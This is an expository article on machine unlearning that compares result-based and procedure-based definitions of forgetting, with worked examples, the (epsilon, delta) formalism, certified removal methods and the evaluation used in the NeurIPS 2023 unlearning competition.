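# Should machine unlearning be specified by its result or by its procedure?

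## What unlearning is asked to do, and two ways to specify it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer carries the effect of some of its training data, or no longer has a particular piece of knowledge or ability. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) introduced the term for reversing the effects of a piece of data on everything a learning system had derived from it. The surest way to do this is to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted data. For a large model that takes a great deal of computation, so most research looks for methods that need less.

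Anyone who proposes an unlearning method that takes less compute has to say what would count as success. They can define success by the final model or by the steps used to produce it. The two definitions often lead to the same verdict, but when they don't, anyone checking a claim of deletion needs to know which one they are applying.

### How training works

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters (or weights). The example model in Google's beginner lesson *Linear regression* uses a car's heaviness to predict how many miles it will go on a gallon of fuel. It has two parameters, one that multiplies the heaviness and one that is added to the product. A large language model has billions of parameters, but developers set them in much the same way.

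They first choose a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers in the data. Training then starts from random parameters. The computer works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the loss, adjusts the parameters a little accordingly, and repeats until the loss stops falling. This procedure, called gradient descent, takes around a thousand rounds in the car example and ends with a multiplier of −5.44 (heavier cars go less far) and an added constant of 35.94.

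With a big dataset it would be wasteful to consult every example before every small move, so each step uses a minibatch, a handful of examples, and averages over them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write the step for a batch of *b* examples in a form equivalent to this:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η · (1/*b*) · [∇L(*w*ₜ, *x*₁) + … + ∇L(*w*ₜ, *x*_b)]

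Here *w*ₜ is all the parameters after *t* steps, η sets the step size, and ∇L(*w*ₜ, *x*ᵢ) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on example *x*ᵢ rises fastest. Because of the minus sign, the parameters move in the opposite direction.

Training involves chance in the starting parameters and the order of the batches. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, fixes both. For the car model the seed hardly matters, because its loss has a single lowest point and gradient descent finds it from any starting point. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that repeating the same training with different seeds yields slightly different weights each time. "The model trained on this dataset" is therefore shorthand for a distribution of possible models.

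Fine-tuning means taking further gradient steps from an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. It is the usual way to adapt a large model and to try to make one forget. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) describes much of the practical work as a few more gradient steps, chosen by rule of thumb, that push the model towards what a retrained one would presumably do.

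### Why deleting the record is not enough

Deleting a record's row removes it from a database, but a model trained on that record has no corresponding row to delete. During training, the record contributed one term to a minibatch average, which changed the parameters. Every later step, including steps on other people's data, started from parameters that the record had influenced. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, note that removing a user's data from the database may keep it from influencing future models, though perhaps not if the old models serve as inputs to the new ones. The existing model remains unchanged, and attackers can extract information about particular training examples from models trained in standard ways.

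Cao and Yang describe a more everyday case, in which a member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched Google for the television show *Jeopardy!*. The lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after he had deleted the search from his history. Cao and Yang call the trail of data computed from a record its "lineage", and they wanted systems that could forget both.

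People ask for unlearning for several reasons. A person may withdraw permission to use her data, which she has a legal right to do in some places. An author or a newspaper may object that a model was trained on copyrighted text. A developer may discover that some of the training data is mislabeled or that an attacker planted it. A developer may also want to remove knowledge from a model that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

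For the last request, unlike the others, nobody can easily list the examples to be removed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) observe in *Position*, a paper on the field's terminology, that someone first has to decide whether the model should withhold only step-by-step instructions for weapons or a good deal of ordinary chemistry as well. When a list does exist, the listed examples are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is called the retain set. The original model is the model before any deletion, and the retrained model is one trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

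### A model that is a single number

Suppose there are four records, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the "model" is their mean, 5. The person who supplied the 8 asks for it to be deleted. The forget set is the 8, the retain set is 2, 4 and 6, and retraining on the retain set gives a model of 4.

The curator (whoever holds the data and publishes the model) can get the 4 by recomputing the mean from the remaining records, (2 + 4 + 6) / 3 = 4. If she kept the original sum and count, she can instead subtract the deleted record from both, (20 − 8) / (4 − 1) = 4. The two methods take similar work with four records, but with four billion, the first requires another pass through all the remaining data, while the second still takes only two subtractions and a division.

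The subtraction is a small example of Cao and Yang's method. They rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depends on the data only through a small number of sums, and saved those sums along with the model. To forget an example, they subtract its share from each sum and recompute the model. On a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took 987 milliseconds, compared with 26 hours for retraining, and gave the same predictions. On a detector of malicious PDF files, it saved almost no time, because the dataset held only 65 files and starting the program took most of the time.

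They scored their systems on two separate measures. Completeness is the share of inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained one give the same prediction. Timeliness is how much faster unlearning is than retraining. It helps to keep the definition of forgetting separate from the method of computing it. The requirement that the answer be 4 is part of a definition, while subtraction is one way to compute that answer. Somebody who objects that retraining takes too much computation is objecting to the method, not the definition. Somebody with a very fast method that returns 4.2 still has to argue that 4.2 is close enough.

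A result that is hard to compute can easily seem hard to define. Suppose the curator kept only the mean, 5, and not the sum or the count. The records might have been 2, 4, 6 and 8, in which case deleting the 8 should give a mean of 4. But they might have been just 2 and 8, which also have a mean of 5, and then the result should be 2. She cannot tell which result is correct from the old mean and the deleted record alone.

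Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that this happens with several standard learning methods. One example is a learner that places its dividing line at the smallest positive example. If that example is deleted, the line should move to the next smallest, which the model never recorded. For datasets of *n* points drawn from *N* possible values, ordinary training of this kind keeps about log(*N*/*n*) bits of information about the data. A model that must support the deletion of up to *m* points, with no other information available, must keep at least on the order of *m* times as much. In all these cases the right answer after deletion is well defined, but the curator has discarded the information needed to find it.

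Neural networks are also harder because the gradient a record contributes depends on the parameters at that step, and so on all the records that came before. This leaves no fixed contribution to subtract after training. For learners that train iteratively, Cao and Yang proposed removing the record's contribution from the final state, then training on the remaining data until the model converges again. On the PDF detector, this took an average of 2.4 rounds, compared with 42 for retraining. The result is exactly the retrained model if training can converge to only one point, which is not true of neural networks in general.

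In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) instead designed a model to suit the subtraction. Its first stage is a bank of image filters that they designed by hand before looking at any data, and an exact formula computes the rest from stored sums. Their pipeline also makes discrete choices, such as which of several settings scores best, and a deletion can change the choice when scores are close. They worked out which choices were close enough to change and rechecked only those. In 2,400 deletion requests on three image datasets, the result always matched retraining, up to rounding error.

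The guarantee comes with lower accuracy. The hand-designed version correctly classifies 49% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Using features from a large pretrained network raises that to 98%, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the data that network was trained on.

### Judging the result or judging the steps

Under an end-state specification, unlearning succeeds if it produces the right model, or the right distribution of models, whatever steps were used. In the example, the result must be 4. An end-state specification that covers only the model's outputs is called behavioural. Under a procedural specification, unlearning succeeds if somebody carried out a stated computation, which in the example means subtracting the record from the sum, lowering the count by one, dividing, and replacing the published number. An auditor would therefore need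 evidence of those steps, whereas under an end-state specification the auditor would inspect the 4.

Cao and Yang's completeness is a measure of the end state, and most later formal definitions also specify unlearning by its result. Thudi and colleagues argue instead that a company can justify a claim of unlearning only by the process it carried out, never by the model it ended up with. Liu makes a similar but narrower point about methods that keep each part of the data in its own component of the model. For these, he writes, "the algorithm is the proof". The field's vocabulary often obscures the choice, and Triantafillou and colleagues complain that a phrase like "data unlearning" leaves unclear whether the speaker means an outcome or a mechanism.

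An end-state specification also does not have to use the retrained model as its target. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, consider a system that answers every deletion request with the same fixed, untrained model. That model is useless, but it reveals nothing about the deleted record, even though it fails any test of resemblance to retraining.

A curator could ignore the request, keep all four records in her file, and still publish 4 by mistyping the old mean of 5. She would meet an end-state specification applied to the published number, since 4 is what she would have published if the 8 had never been in the file, but she would not meet a procedural specification, since she did nothing to remove the record. The next time she typed the mean correctly, she would publish 5 again.

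Defenders of the end-state view can reasonably reply that a method must produce the right result for every possible dataset and request, as the formal definitions require. Her "method" fails that requirement. If the records had been 2, 4, 6 and 12, with a mean of 6, the same slip would have produced 5, but the correct mean after deleting the 12 would have been 4. However, this reply judges the method by its results across many cases, and an outsider with only one published number has no other cases to check.

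A second curator subtracts, divides and publishes the 4, and she can show each step. She also keeps a note of the old 5 in a drawer. Anyone who finds the note and knows how many records there were can recover the deleted record by computing 4 × 5 − 3 × 4 = 8. She meets the procedural specification as stated, because no step required her to destroy the note, and she also meets a behavioural specification. She fails an end-state specification that covers everything she stores, because the drawer would have held no 5 if the 8 had never been there.

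Neel and colleagues call an unlearning algorithm "perfect" if its whole saved state, and not only its published output, is statistically indistinguishable from what retraining would have left. Some of their algorithms keep a secret state that doesn't meet this standard, which makes deletion more efficient but requires more trust in the system's security. Chourasia and Shah think this trust is misplaced. They construct an algorithm that satisfies an approximate version of the match-retraining test at every release, but each release reveals a little of what the hidden state retains about a deleted record, so someone who sees enough releases can identify the record.

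The old answer is just as revealing in models larger than the curator's example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attacked their own exact deletions on small models, which they had deliberately overfitted so that they would leak information about their training data. An attacker with only the new model did no better than chance at identifying the deleted records. With the old model as well, the attacker scored 0.9998 for a single deletion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attacker doesn't need access to the curator's files to make such a comparison, since anyone who wrote down the 5 when she published it can do the same calculation.

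*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) gives the broadest end-state specification of this sort. It requires the collector's memory, and everything that passed between the collector and third parties, to be the same or nearly the same as if the person had never handed over the data. On a strict reading, this rules out publishing the exact 5 in the first place.

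One could instead fix the procedural specification by adding a step to destroy every copy of the old answer. An auditor would then have to establish that no copy exists, but Garg and colleagues note that a collector cannot in general prove this, since a dishonest one could have secretly made another. An inspector who tries to compare a collector's entire memory with what it should contain has the same problem, because she sees only the memory the collector shows her. Garg and colleagues therefore wrote their definition for honest collectors, who want to forget and need a way to tell whether their systems do.

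## Indistinguishability from retraining as a definition

Most formal definitions of unlearning take the retrained model as their target. For the curator's mean, that target is always 4, but it is less clear when training involves chance. Ginart, Guan and colleagues took up this question in *Making AI Forget You* (2019) after one of them received an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people. The email said that some participants had withdrawn and researchers could no longer use their data.

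### Matching a distribution

Retrained models vary with the random seed, so retraining itself would fail a definition that required an unlearned model to equal one particular retrained model. The distribution, meaning how likely each possible model is, stays the same from one run to the next, and Ginart and colleagues define deletion as matching that distribution.

Let *D* be the dataset, *F* the forget set and *D*∖*F* the retain set. *A* is the training algorithm, and *A*(*D*) is the model it produces from *D*. *U* is the unlearning algorithm. It takes the original model, the forget set and the dataset, and returns a new model. Unlearning is exact if, for every *D*, every *F* and every set *S* of possible models,

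Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*, *D*) ∈ *S*] = Pr[*A*(*D*∖*F*) ∈ *S*]

Pr is the probability over the random choices in training and unlearning, and ∈ means "belongs to". *S* can stand for any property a model might have, such as classifying a certain photo as a cat. Unlearned models must have each such property exactly as often as retrained ones.

Suppose the curator's model is now one record picked at random from 2, 4, 6 and 8, instead of their mean. After the 8 is deleted, retraining would pick each remaining record with probability 1/3. She can get the same distribution with less work by keeping her original pick unless it was the 8, and otherwise picking again from the other three. The probability of ending up with the 2 is then 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/3, and the same is true of the 4 and the 6. The unlearning is exact, even though her model stays the same three times out of four.

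A curator who always replaces the 8 with a 6 publishes only numbers that retraining could have produced, but she publishes 6 half the time instead of a third of the time, so her method fails the definition. Neel and colleagues note that one well-known method, which splits the data among several separately trained models, has only the weaker guarantee that retraining could have produced the result.

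Ginart and colleagues applied the keep-or-redo idea to k-means, a method that sorts data points into groups and represents each group by its centre. They rounded the centres to a grid, so that deleting one point seldom moves a rounded centre. When a deletion request arrives, their program retrains only if a rounded centre would have moved or the deleted point was one of the randomly chosen starting centres. On six datasets, this method and a second one that divides the data into parts were on average over a hundred times faster than the usual algorithm.

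The keep-or-redo rule works only if people choose their requests without looking at the model. Suppose the curator publishes 2, and someone who has seen it asks her to delete the 8. She will certainly keep the 2, but retraining would have produced it only a third of the time. Ginart and colleagues' basic definition therefore assumes that requests don't depend on the model, and their "robust" version drops that assumption. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the same failure affects models whose features are cluster centres picked at random from the training data. Their own hand-written models avoid it because they involve no random choices that a requester could exploit.

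### Allowing a small difference

Exact unlearning is rarely feasible for large models, so most formal work allows the two distributions to differ slightly. An algorithm *U* achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning for the training algorithm *A* if, for every *D*, *F* and *S*,

Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*, *D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D*∖*F*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Pr[*A*(*D*∖*F*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*, *D*) ∈ *S*] + δ

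Here e is the constant 2.718…, and ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. With ε = 0.1, no property can be more than about 1.11 times as likely in one case as in the other, and with ε = 1 the limit is about 2.72. The δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for rare events. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes.

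(ε, δ)-unlearning limits how well a tester who sees one model can guess whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. If the two are equally likely beforehand, even the best tester is right with probability at most (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1). When δ is negligible, that is about 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) bases its definition directly on this guessing game, setting a minimum miss rate for the tester at each false alarm rate.

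The δ has to be very small, because the definition allows unlearning to fail completely with probability δ. Suppose δ is 0.0001, and a company ignores one request in ten thousand, chosen at random, and retrains after each of the others. The company meets the definition with ε = 0, even though it does nothing for the people whose requests it ignores.

The two inequalities limit the difference in both directions. An early approximate definition by Ginart and colleagues had only one, and they point out that it allows some models to be possible under retraining but impossible under the deletion method. Anyone who saw such a model would know that the curator had retrained.

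### The debt to differential privacy

The inequalities come from differential privacy, a standard introduced in 2006 for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them. An algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record barely changes the distribution of its outputs, where ε and δ limit how much it can change. Differential privacy compares *A*(*D*) with *A*(*D*∖*F*), where *F* is a single record. The definition of unlearning replaces *A*(*D*) with *U*(*A*(*D*), *F*, *D*), so the curator can correct the model before the comparison.

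In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) call their version of the definition certified removal. They observe that if training is already differentially private, *U* can return the model unchanged, because there is nothing to remove if the algorithm "never memorizes the training data in the first place".

A model can support perfect deletion without providing any privacy. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by finding the most similar stored example. Erasing an example from its store is exact unlearning and takes almost no time, but until it is erased, anyone who can open the model can read it. Ginart and colleagues add that even a "model" consisting of the whole dataset in plain text would support deletion.

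Guo and colleagues place certified removal between two extremes. Retraining keeps the model accurate but takes a lot of computation for every deletion. Training with differential privacy means that deletions need no extra computation, but most models trained that way are much less accurate.

### Doing nothing to a noisy mean

The curator can make her mean differentially private by adding Gaussian noise, a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation σ sets the size of the noise, and about two thirds of draws fall within one σ of zero. The number she publishes then varies around 5 if she ignores the request to delete the 8, and around 4 if she retrains.

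A tester who knows both means but sees only one published number does best by guessing "ignored" above 4.5 and "retrained" below it. The guess is right with probability Φ(1/(2σ)), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below the point *z* standard deviations above its centre. Without noise, the tester is always right. With σ = 1, the tester is right about 69% of the time, and with σ = 10, about 52%, which is barely better than chance.

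Neel and colleagues use a formula that turns such examples into values of ε and δ. For two bell curves of the same width whose centres are a distance Δ apart,

ε = Δ²/(2σ²) + (Δ/σ) · √(2 ln(1/δ))

With Δ = 1 and δ = 0.0001, this gives ε ≈ 0.43 for σ = 10 and ε ≈ 4.8 for σ = 1. An ε of 4.8 allows one probability to be about 120 times the other, even though the tester is right only 69% of the time, because a few unusual outputs are strong evidence of whether the curator complied. For example, a published 9 is about 90 times as likely if the curator ignored the request as if the curator honored it when σ = 1, but only 1.05 times as likely when σ = 10. The ratio keeps growing for more extreme outputs, so Gaussian noise always needs a δ above zero.

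Doing nothing can therefore count as unlearning, because of the noise the curator added before anyone asked for a deletion. That noise makes her published number less accurate. With σ = 10, it falls within 1 of the true mean only 8% of the time, even though the records range only from 2 to 8. Similarly, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto note in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* that adding enough noise to a neural network's parameters achieves total forgetting but leaves the model useless.

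The noise must also be large enough for every possible dataset. If the deleted record had been 80 instead of 8, the two means would have been 23 and 4, and the tester would have been right 83% of the time even with σ = 10. The curator therefore has to limit in advance how large a record can be.

With a lot of data, the noise can be tiny. If the curator has a million records, each between 0 and 10, deleting one moves the mean by at most 0.00001. Noise with σ = 0.0001 then limits the tester to about 52% accuracy, and nobody using the mean would notice it. But if she ignores a hundred requests, the true mean could move by as much as 0.001, ten times σ, and a tester would almost never be wrong. Ginart and colleagues identified this as a practical difficulty, since the curator has to decide during training how many future requests she wants to be able to ignore.

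Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, study how many deletions a model can support before its predictions on new data become too inaccurate. For a model with *d* parameters trained on *n* examples, training with differential privacy and ignoring deletion requests supports a number of deletions proportional to about *n*/√*d*. For convex losses, they also designed an algorithm that uses the deleted examples to correct the model, which supports a number proportional to about *n*/*d*^¼. With 10,000 parameters, and leaving constants aside, that is ten times as many. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, later established the limit on how many deletions methods based on differential privacy can support.

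### A correction plus noise

The method of Guo and colleagues shows how such a correction works. It applies to linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a parameter and add up the results. They tested it first on telling handwritten 3s from 8s. Training minimises the loss

L(*w*) = [ℓ₁(*w*) + … + ℓₙ(*w*)] + (λ*n*/2)·‖*w*‖² + *b*·*w*

where *w* is the list of parameters and ℓᵢ(*w*) is the loss on example *i*. The middle term penalises large parameters, with λ setting the strength of the penalty, and ensures that the loss has a single lowest point. The last term is the noise. Before training, the computer draws a random list of numbers *b*, which tilts the loss in a random direction and so shifts its lowest point slightly. Training finds that point, *w*\*.

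Now someone asks to delete example *n*. At *w*\* the slope of the full loss is zero, but without example *n* it no longer is. Let Δ now stand for the deleted example's contribution to the slope, which is the gradient of ℓₙ at *w*\* plus λ*w*\*, its share of the penalty. Let *H* be the Hessian of the remaining loss, a table of how quickly its slope changes as the parameters change. The corrected model is

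*w*⁻ = *w*\* + *H*⁻¹Δ

This is called a Newton step. It approximates the remaining loss by a parabola with the same slope and curvature at *w*\*, then moves to the bottom of that parabola.

One can check it on the curator's mean, the number *w* that minimises the sum of squared distances to the records. At *w* = 5, the gradient of (*w* − 8)² is −6. Each of the three remaining records contributes a curvature of 2, for a total of 6. The step gives 5 + (−6)/6 = 4, which is exactly the retrained answer because a sum of squares is a parabola. For the same reason, Guo and colleagues need no noise for models trained on squared error.

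The loss they used for the handwritten digits is not a parabola, so the step lands close to the new lowest point but not on it. They call the small slope that remains there the gradient residual. They prove an upper limit on its size that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset.

A small residual alone doesn't make a model indistinguishable from the retrained one. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which each training example has its own parameter, which stays at zero if the example was never in the data. A deletion method that shrinks the parameter to 0.001 brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees 0.001 instead of 0 knows that the example was in the data.

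The random tilt *b* hides the residual. If a residual slope *u* remains at *w*⁻, then retraining with the tilt *b* − *u* instead of *b* would have produced exactly *w*⁻. An outsider doesn't know the tilt. When the noise is much larger than *u*, the tilts *b* and *b* − *u* are almost equally likely, so the outsider can hardly tell whether *w*⁻ came from a correction or from retraining. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the standard deviation of the noise must be about 4.4 times the limit on the residual.

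Residuals add up over repeated deletions, so the program keeps a running total of their upper bounds and retrains with fresh noise once the total exceeds what the original noise can hide. Deleting an oddly shaped digit adds more to the total than deleting a typical one, because the odd digit had more influence on the parameters.

On the digits, a deletion took 0.04 seconds, while training took 15.6 seconds. With a million photographs of scenes, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3% when the classifier had to support more than 10,000 deletions before retraining. That classifier used features from a network trained on other images, and the guarantee didn't cover that network's training data.

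Guo and colleagues also compared their correction with leaving the model unchanged after removal requests. Using photographs of house numbers, they trained one network with enough privacy noise that the curator could ignore ten requests. In a second system, they used a private network only to extract features and corrected a linear classifier on top. At ε of about 0.1, the first network classified 22.7% of images correctly, and the second system 71.2%.

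Where exact deletion is possible, it avoids the noise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured 96.2% accuracy on a linear classifier with exact deletion and 94.8% with certified removal. Neither approach extends to an ordinary deep network trained from start to finish. The proof by Guo and colleagues requires a loss with a single lowest point, which deep networks don't have.

### What the definitions compare

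Four influential versions of the definition differ in what the curator has to match.

| Version | Result of the deletion | What it must resemble | How closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginart and colleagues | The model and any stored working data | The same, after retraining | Exactly, in distribution |
| Guo and colleagues | The corrected parameters | The retrained parameters | Within ε, or within ε and δ |
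| Neel and colleagues | The published parameters, after any series of additions and deletions | The parameters published after retraining | Within ε and δ |
| Sekhari and colleagues | The parameters that *U* returns for the request | The parameters that *U* returns for an empty request, starting from a retrained model | Within ε and δ |

After each request, Neel and colleagues' algorithm takes a few more gradient steps on the current data and adds Gaussian noise to the copy of the model it publishes. In the basic version, only the published copies have to be indistinguishable from those that retraining would produce.

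Under the definition of Guo and colleagues, if the deletion method *U* leaves noise in the model, the retrained model must contain noise too. The curator therefore has to add noise during training, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion. Sekhari and colleagues avoid this by changing the reference to a retrained model on which *U* has also been run. *U* can then add the noise, and the model stays noise-free until the first request.

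This makes the definition too easy to satisfy. An algorithm that returns the same fixed model whatever it receives passes because its outputs are identical on both sides of the comparison, though it would fail the other three versions. Sekhari and colleagues rule it out by separately requiring that the model still predict well on new data.

All four versions compare the model's parameters rather than its answers. Neel and colleagues use "outputs" to mean the published parameters. A guarantee about parameters also covers answers, because anything computed from the parameters is at least as hard to tell apart as the parameters themselves. Golatkar and colleagues prove a result of this kind for what they call readout functions, which are any calculations an attacker might perform on the parameters.

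A guarantee about a model's answers doesn't necessarily cover its parameters, since a network can hold information that never appears in its answers. Yoon and colleagues accept either kind of comparison as long as the reference is a retrained model. *The Unseen Threat* argues that comparing chosen readouts is more practical than comparing whole distributions of models.

Some recent versions change other parts of the definition. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares the whole series of models a curator releases with the series that retraining would have produced. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) requires the guarantee to hold only for most datasets, so a person whose data is in one of the remaining datasets has no guarantee.

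### Why the right answers can remain

Under these definitions, a model that has forgotten an example should get it wrong only as often as a retrained model would, though people often expect forgetting to cause an error. A model trained on thousands of cat photos will still recognise a deleted one, because it learned what cats look like from the others. Golatkar and colleagues give the example of a collection of face photographs, where anyone can infer, without looking at the model, that the deleted faces probably had two eyes.

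The memorisation score, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work, measures how much exact unlearning should change a model's success on an example. It is the probability that a model classifies the example correctly when the example was in its training data, minus the same probability when it wasn't. If the probability for an ordinary cat photo is 99% with the photo in the training data and 98% without it, exact unlearning should lower the model's success on that photo by only one percentage point.

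The score is much higher for a cat photo that somebody mislabeled "chair". A model can learn the wrong label by training on that photo, but would hardly ever predict "chair" if it were trained without it. After exact unlearning, the model should go back to predicting "cat".

Some tests of language models nevertheless count every wrong answer about the forget set as progress. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model can get the best possible score on these tests by refusing every such question, whereas a retrained model would still get some answers partly right. Somebody who wants the model to know nothing about a subject needs a target other than retraining without a few listed examples.

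### A model, an algorithm or a run

A company that says it has unlearned someone's data could mean that its current model is unaffected by the data, that its unlearning algorithm produces models with the right distribution, or that its staff ran that algorithm on that person's data on a certain day.

(ε, δ)-unlearning is a property of an algorithm, and a single output can't have it, just as a single throw of a die can't be fair or unfair. Suppose the curator publishes 4.3, using noise with σ = 1. She could have got it by adding noise to 4 or to 5, and 4.3 is only about 1.2 times as likely if she started from 4 as if she started from 5. That ratio doesn't make 4.3 (ε, δ)-unlearned, because the definition also covers the probabilities of the other numbers she might have published.

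Two hypothetical curators have the same four records. One adds noise with σ = 10, draws a value very close to zero, and publishes 5.0. The other publishes 5.0 without adding noise. Both then ignore a request to delete the 8. The curator who used noise meets the definition for that request, with ε ≈ 0.43 and δ = 0.0001. The other fails it for every ε and every δ below 1, although the two differ only in how they arrived at the 5.0.

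This makes (ε, δ)-unlearning partly a statement about a procedure, although its target is an end state. The guarantee in Guo and colleagues' method also depends partly on the procedure. If an engineer sets the tilt *b* to zero instead of drawing it at random, every later step of the calculation stays the same, but the guarantee no longer holds.

The definition is only partly procedural because it leaves the steps open. Retraining, picking again, taking a Newton step and doing nothing can all qualify if they give the right distribution. A fully procedural specification would name one of these and require the curator to carry it out.

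A proof about the algorithm also doesn't show what happened in a particular run. The person who asked for the deletion wants to know whether the curator ran the algorithm this time, drew the noise honestly and put all their records in the forget set. An inspector with a copy of the algorithm could run it many times and test statistically whether the results match retraining, but she still wouldn't know what produced the model in use.

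If training and unlearning are both deterministic, she can learn a little more from the published model, because a curator who publishes 5 instead of 4 has certainly not deleted the 8. With noise, she can't be certain even of that. If σ = 1, a published 9 would make her very suspicious, but a curator who had honestly retrained could still have drawn it.

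## Testing whether a model matches a retrained one

An inspector who can run the curator's training and deletion algorithms can produce a few hundred unlearned models and a few hundred retrained ones and look for differences between the two groups. Researchers test neural networks this way when they can't prove that a fast deletion method meets the (ε, δ) definition.

Researchers compare the models' outputs rather than their parameters, because a few hundred sampled models reveal almost nothing about a distribution over millions of parameters. They show each model one example from the forget set and record a single number, usually based on the probability *p* that the model assigns to the correct label. A common choice is the logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1. For example, a *p* of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6, and 0.999 becomes 6.9.

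### From a tester's mistakes to ε

The tester needs a rule for guessing whether a model was unlearned or retrained, such as "unlearned if the output is above this threshold". *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes such a rule by two error rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models the tester mistakes for retrained ones. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models she mistakes for unlearned ones.

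If ε and δ are small, no rule can make both rates small. Let *S* be the set of outputs for which she guesses "unlearned". An unlearned model's output is in *S* with probability 1 − FPR, and a retrained model's with probability FNR. The first inequality in the definition then becomes

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ

which means that ε is at least ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR). The outputs for which she guesses "retrained" give the same formula with the two rates swapped. Her estimate is the larger of the two:

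ε̂ = max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }

If the curator ignores the request to delete the 8 and adds noise with σ = 1, her numbers vary around 5 instead of 4. With a threshold of 4.5, both error rates are 31%, and the estimate is ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.8. With a threshold of 7, the tester misses almost 98% of the unlearned numbers but wrongly flags only 0.135% of the retrained ones, and the estimate rises to 2.8. Apart from sampling error, every rule gives a lower limit on the true ε, so the tester should try many rules and keep the highest estimate.

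She also needs many models. Only about one retrained number in 740 exceeds 7, so with 512 of them there is an even chance that none will. Her estimated false negative rate would then be zero, and she couldn't divide by it.

### The NeurIPS competition

Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues used this method to score the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The competition ran from September to November 2023 and drew 1,121 teams. The task was to remove the influence of some people's photographs from a model that predicts a person's age group from their face. The forget set held about 2% of the training photographs, and the organisers never split one person's photographs between the forget set and the retain set. Entrants submitted code without seeing the photographs, the trained models or the details of the attacks.

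The organisers adopted a weaker version of (ε, δ)-unlearning, which covers one dataset and one forget set instead of all possible ones. They ran each entry 512 times from the same original model and compared the results with 512 retrained models. The 512 runs had to finish within eight hours.

For each forgotten photograph, they tried many rules with one threshold and many with two. A two-threshold rule assigns outputs between the thresholds to whichever group is more tightly bunched. They kept the highest ε for each photograph. They discarded any rule that made errors of only one kind, assuming that testing it on more models would have revealed errors of the other kind too.

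The organisers then gave each photograph points that halved with every additional 0.5 of ε, and averaged the points to get the entry's forgetting score. They multiplied this by the unlearned model's accuracy relative to retraining, once for the retain set and once for new photographs, to get the final score. A model with 90% of the retrained accuracy on both would keep 81% of its forgetting score.

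Most of the leading entries damaged the model, then repaired it by training on the retain set. The entry with the best forgetting score reset 99% of the weights, and its score fell the most when the organisers adjusted for accuracy. Several leading entries beat the published methods that the organisers tested, but the entrants had designed their entries to do well on this score. Only some of these entries kept their lead on a second dataset, of handwritten characters, without extensive retuning.

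Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues also checked a common measure that takes much less computation, the difference in accuracy on the forget set between the unlearned model and a retrained one. Methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores. Average accuracy can match even when the unlearned model's outputs on many individual photographs differ from a retrained model's.

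Their own measure takes far more computation. In the most careful version, they made 20 separate estimates for each method, each with 1,024 new original models and 1,024 new retrained ones, or 20,480 of each in total. Reusing a single set of 1,024 gave similar scores and the same ranking. The competition's version, which used a single original model, underrated one of the leading entries.

The organisers acknowledge that approximate unlearning makes little sense if checking it takes more computation than retraining. One thorough evaluation could serve for many later deletions, but only if a method that works on one forget set also works on others. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. It tested 23 methods in six scenarios, such as deleting a whole class of images or the images with the lowest loss. Even methods that had won unlearning competitions did well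 in some scenarios and poorly in others.

### Fitting the test to each example

Membership inference means guessing from a model's responses whether a particular example was in its training data. It often works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they trained on. To test unlearning, an attacker instead guesses whether the model trained on the example and then unlearned it, or never trained on it.

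Many papers use one rule for all examples. The tester collects the model's losses on half of the forget set and on an equal number of unseen examples, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. She then tests the classifier on the other half of the forget set and on more unseen examples. If it is right only about half the time, the unlearning counts as successful.

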